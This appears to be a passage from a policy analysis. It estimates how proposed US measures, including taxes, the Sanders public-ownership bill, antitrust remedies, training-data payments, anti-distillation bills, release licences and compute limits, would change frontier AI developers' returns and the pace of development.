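A national ban on non-compete agreements would change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because California already refuses to enforce most of them. Weaker trade-secret law would matter more, and evidence from American manufacturing suggests it might reduce research spending. But the leading developers would also learn more from each other, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

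Developers would respond by telling fewer people about their methods. *Copyright & AI*, an essay on what intellectual property is for, similarly argues that if copyright on software disappeared, companies would stop giving customers copies of their programs and run everything on their own servers. Closed AI developers already do this. Companies that publish weights under a licence with conditions are the most likely to change, because they could no longer enforce the conditions and might stop publishing.

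Denying copyright to AI-generated text would mostly confirm existing American law. An appeals court held in 2022 that a patent needs a human inventor, but a stricter rule might bar patents on anything that AI helped to invent. Under that rule, a drug company that expected to earn $1 billion from a molecule with a patent and $200 million without one would pay much less for a model that designs molecules. But most of the work that frontier models do now, such as programming, doesn't depend on patents, so developers' revenue would barely change, and the rule would harm drug research more than AI research.

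*The Anti-Constitutional IP Clause* (2025) recommends replacing exclusive rights with prizes, because prizes reward inventors without restricting access to the results. The prizes would have to be large to replace developers' profits. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, a prize that covered only the compute it doesn't use to serve customers would cost about $13 billion a year. A government that paid that much would sustain frontier development rather than slow it.

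### Taxes on exceptional profits

A tax on profits above a normal return on investment can raise a lot of revenue without changing research budgets. Suppose the government takes half of a developer's profit and lets the developer deduct all research spending. The last dollar of a training budget then brings in 50 cents after tax instead of a dollar, but it also costs the developer only 50 cents, so the most profitable budget stays the same.

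If the developer can't deduct research spending, the same 50 per cent tax halves its return on a training run. The elasticity from drug research implies a 33 per cent cut in spending and a delay of 1.7 to 4.4 months. A tax on AI revenue works in much the same way.

Even a tax with full deductions could discourage investors if it gave no relief for losses on failed developers. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of five developers. Four fail, and the fifth is worth $100 billion. A 50 per cent tax on the winner's $90 billion gain would leave the investors with $55 billion for the $50 billion they put in, a poor reward for the risk. If the government also refunded half of the $40 billion they lost, they would have $75 billion.

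A tax on current profits would collect little from OpenAI or Anthropic, which are not yet reliably profitable, but investors would still take it into account. Companies might move their patents and contracts to countries with lower taxes, but their data centres and staff are harder to move.

### Senator Sanders's public ownership bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to the public. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares. The tax would apply to any company whose AI sales reach $200 million a year, including those that reach that level later (Newsday, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official co-sponsors in the Senate.

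For a company that already has $200 million in sales, the tax falls on past investment. Its present owners would lose half of their holdings, but anyone who bought new shares afterwards would keep the full return. If investors saw a one in ten chance of a second 50 per cent levy, the expected return would fall by 5 per cent and research spending by about 3 per cent. Investors in a start-up still below the threshold would face a much larger loss, because they would know in advance that half of a successful company would go to the fund. The bill would therefore discourage newcomers more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Some start-ups might try to stay below the threshold or set up in another country.

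The bill would also make companies such as Google separate their AI business from their other businesses, which could slow frontier development more than the tax would. Google can now fund Gemini from its search profits. An independent Gemini company would have to raise money from investors, as OpenAI does, and those investors would share control with a government commission.

Sanders also wants the public to receive cash. A 5 per cent annual dividend on a $7 trillion fund comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. If the companies paid all their shareholders at that rate, it would cost them $700 billion a year, nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The fund could instead raise the cash by selling some of its shares each year, but it would gradually lose its influence over the companies.

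Sanders intends that influence to be the bill's brake on AI development. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. Sanders told Roll Call (2026) that the public should have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. It is hard to predict whether the commission would use that power to slow research, since the government would also earn more if the companies grew.

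Others want the public to have a stake in AI companies without controlling them. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and President Trump has talked about the government owning part of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that taxes on relevant companies could pay for a universal basic income. A small, passive stake would change who receives some of the profits but have almost no effect on research.

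### Antitrust remedies

Competition authorities could forbid exclusive deals between cloud companies and developers, require products to work with competing models, or separate a company's models from its applications. Separation would reduce profits most for products that customers find hard to leave. In the two-period economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a merger between a developer and the company that adapts its AI model raises their joint profit and benefits consumers when experience with that AI model is very valuable. When experience matters less, the merged company can do worse because it can no longer switch to a better competitor. Forcing Anthropic to sell Claude Code could therefore reduce its returns substantially, while a similar order against a company whose customers switch easily might cost it nothing.

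Antitrust cases take years and bind only the companies that lose them, so they would probably have little effect on current training budgets. The exception is a remedy that cuts a frontier developer off from a rich parent company.

Looser antitrust law could slow frontier AI development more than stricter law does. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to train more slowly might count as illegal collusion, and Anthropic has signalled that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill. A broad enough exemption could protect an agreement to slow down, but a narrow one might cover only the exchange of information about security threats.

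### Payments for training data

Making developers pay for the books, articles and images they train on would raise their costs but leave them the same share of the value their models create. A flat fee of $500 million for a large archive wouldn't change the best compute budget for a developer that can afford it, because a bigger training run wouldn't raise the fee. A charge on each use of the data, by contrast, would raise the cost of making a run larger.

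The size of a charge for training data matters more than the principle of charging. *Copyright & AI* uses a hypothetical price of $1 per token. At that price, the data for a model trained on ten trillion tokens would cost $10 trillion, and nobody would train one. A fee of one thousandth of a cent per token would cost $100 million, about as much as the compute for a single large training run.

Payments to license training text would burden smaller developers most, and the weaker competition would partly offset the cost to leading developers. Developers could also replace some licensed text with text generated by other models.

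### Proposals that would raise returns

Most of the measures that Congress was considering in late 2026 would protect American developers from imitation. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) targets foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the government would publish a list of these companies and could sanction them or add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the White House released a memorandum against foreign distillation the next day.

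Two later bills are narrower. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) distinguishes extraction attacks from training that respects a developer's terms, which it treats as a legitimate research method. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the claim by its sponsor, Pat Harrigan, that a Chinese company can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending, then overtake when the American industry falters. The 5 to 10 per cent is Harrigan's estimate, and the measured lag is shorter than 6 to 12 months.

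Other bills would limit the use of Chinese open-weight models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two representatives on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying them or any software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Department of Defense and also cover models that learned from the banned ones. Zhou reported in mid-October that neither was law, private companies could still use Chinese models, and the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on it for other reasons. On 20 November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended stronger defences, penalties for illicit extraction and better tracking of Chinese models in American products.

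If these measures slowed the loss of market share from 3.2 to 2.9 log points a year, a frontier model would be worth about 18 per cent more. Research spending would rise by about 10 per cent, and the frontier would arrive two weeks to a month sooner. The gain could easily be smaller, because Moonshot does much of its own research and many distillers already use false accounts to avoid detection. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* predicts that Chinese companies will carry on whatever American law says, while American academics and small developers, who also distil, will stop for fear of being sued. It also cites the investor Kevin Xu's argument that dependence on American models keeps Chinese developers from learning how to take the lead. If so, cutting them off might widen the American lead for a while and narrow it later.

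*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* finds that a large enough penalty can stop all distillation if the developer can detect it reliably. Users would then pay more, because a developer without a competitor can charge monopoly prices. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks existing laws probably can't stop industrial-scale extraction, but wants the House bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

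Congress is also considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes legal protection for American developers that publish weights. If these measures produced American models as cheap as Kimi, restricting Kimi would do little for Anthropic's margins, because its customers could switch to those models instead.

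### Anthropic, its critics and the open-weights letter

In July 2026, after K3 came out, Trump administration officials considered sanctions on Chinese developers, and reports suggested that they might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which about 270 organisations eventually signed. The letter defends open models and calls on the government to give start-ups and researchers more compute and to invest in shared datasets. It supports targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction but opposes restrictions on distillation itself.

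Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and calling harmless open models "a public good". Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights, and also fears that criminals will misuse powerful models. In Amodei's view, a ban on use by American businesses would address neither fear and would only protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic instead supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

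Critics thought Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban. Masnick (2026) argued that distillation is learning from observed results and should not be called theft, and that Anthropic had built its own models on other people's work, including pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made the same complaint and added that Anthropic sells its models to the US government and military. Anthropic's argument about China is therefore about which state holds the capability rather than about safety, though it may still be sound policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks had warned a few days earlier that scrutiny of open models could lead to rules that entrench the largest companies.

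The chip controls Anthropic supports and its action against distillation would slow its competitors, so the critics are right that it would gain commercially. But it opposed the measure that would have most directly shut competitors out of its home market, and its position on distillation is close to the letter's. The complaint about pirated books concerns fairness and has no bearing on whether copying reduces spending on the next model, which is the part of Anthropic's case that matters for the pace of AI.

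The two sides disagree most about safety. According to the letter, defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. Amodei thinks biology may favour attackers, because releasing a virus could take far less time than making and distributing a vaccine. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

### How a slowing policy could backfire

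Most measures that weaken legal protection would make developers more secretive, because secrecy is the cheapest way for them to protect themselves. A company that expected to lose legal protection for its trade secrets would publish fewer papers. Outside researchers would then know less about its models, and competitors would repeat more of its experiments.

A developer could also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research or products. A duty to publish weights would encourage this most, because selling the model would trigger the duty. The public would see slower progress while the company's own progress continued, perhaps faster if the model helped to build its successor. A tax on profit gives a developer less reason to withhold a model, since the developer would earn nothing from a model it didn't use.

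Work could also move to funders that care less about profit. Taboga notes that Chinese developers can draw on state-guided investment funds and vouchers for computing power, and the House Homeland Security Committee describes several of these developers as running heavy losses with state support. A fall in global prices would therefore hurt OpenAI sooner than a state-backed competitor. The frontier wouldn't immediately move to China, though, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and would lose the savings they get from following the leaders.

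Forced openness would also spread dangerous capabilities faster. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of compute. Under a rule requiring publication after six months, Anthropic would have had to publish Mythos Preview in October. A government that later changed its mind could not take back the published models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

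Lower returns might also leave less money for safety work. If a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $500 million on safety, an even 20 per cent cut removes $100 million of safety research. A developer worried about falling behind might cut safety by more to protect its next model. However, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a provider and the companies that build on its AI, finds that a free open-weight alternative gives those companies another option but doesn't change how much they or the provider invest in safety. This finding assumes that the open model behaves just like the provider's, and no one has tested it on real budgets.

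### Whether lower profits would ease the race

Supporters of reducing returns hope that companies will take more care when there is less to win. Reinganum's model of a research race supports part of this, because every firm in it works faster when the reward for winning is larger. With a smaller reward, a company would also lose less money by delaying a model that failed a safety test.

But some policies that reduce developers' returns also shorten the leader's head start, as Bostrom feared openness would. A developer with a four-month lead can spend one month on extra tests and still be first, but not if published weights cut that lead to two weeks.

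A tax on profit has an advantage over a duty to publish because it makes winning less valuable without helping rivals catch up. Neither policy would deter a company or government that wants the lead for its own sake, and lower profits would leave such a company with less money for safety.

### Direct limits on training or release

To delay frontier AI by a year only by reducing developers' returns, a government would have to cut those returns by about 85 per cent, even under the assumptions that give the longest delay. Larsen and Dean estimate that directly limiting the compute used for capability research would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Developers could still earn money from their existing models under such a limit.

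*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would regulate frontier AI directly. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act is a draft with one Republican backer. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body at NIST, require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force. The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

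Requiring a licence to release a model would act much like a measure that cuts returns, because the review would use up some of the developer's lead. If the review took one month and open-weight competitors still caught up four months after the model was ready, the developer would have three months to sell the model before they caught up, instead of four. It could keep training its next model during the review.

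The government tried something similar in June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no practical way to separate customers by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the following quarter, which suggests that a short interruption has little effect on a developer's budget.

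Direct limits can also fail, because a company might hide a training run or move it abroad, and an American limit wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. But inspectors can check the use of a few very large data centres more easily than a tax office can predict how lower profits will change research. Some of the people the limits would affect already want to discuss the pace of AI. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

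| Measure | Effect on developers' returns | How developers might adapt | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights four to six months after sale begins | Large fall | Keep the best models for internal use | Frontier slower by weeks or months, much faster diffusion | Weak; past forced licences were one-off |
| Publish weights after a year | Small fall | Little need to | Faster diffusion, frontier almost unchanged | Weak |
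| Publish small versions of frontier models | Very small fall | Little need to | More outside research | Untested |
| Legal permission to distil | Small or moderate fall | Block accounts, hide reasoning | Profit moves to smaller developers | Weak |
| Weaker trade secrets, no non-competes | Small fall | Tell fewer employees | Unclear, since leaders also learn from each other | Moderate, from other industries |
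| No copyright or patents for AI outputs | Very small fall | Customers rely on secrecy | Little change in AI | Good for copyright, which is already largely the law |
| Tax on profit, with research deductible and losses refunded | Fall, but not on the last dollar of research | Move profits abroad | Redistribution | Strong in theory, untested in AI |
| Tax on revenue, or on profit without deductions | Moderate or large fall | Raise prices, move sales | Slower frontier | Theory and drug research |
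| Sanders's ownership bill | One-time loss for current owners, lasting loss for newcomers | Stay small or start abroad | Redistribution; slower if the commission votes for it or parent companies stop paying | No close precedent |
| Antitrust remedies | Varies by company | Fight in court for years | Mostly redistribution | Weak |
| Payments for training data | Same share of value, higher costs | Use generated text | Little change at moderate prices, fewer small rivals | Mostly theory |
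| Action against distillation | Small rise | Competitors use false accounts or do more research | Slightly faster frontier, slower diffusion | Weak |
| Limits on Chinese open models | Small rise | Customers switch to American open models | Redistribution to American developers | Weak |
| Licence before release | Small fall for each month of delay | Use models internally | Slower diffusion, little effect on training | One short episode |
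| Limits on training compute or capability growth | Depends on the rule | Hide or move training | Slower frontier wherever governments enforce them | Calculations only |
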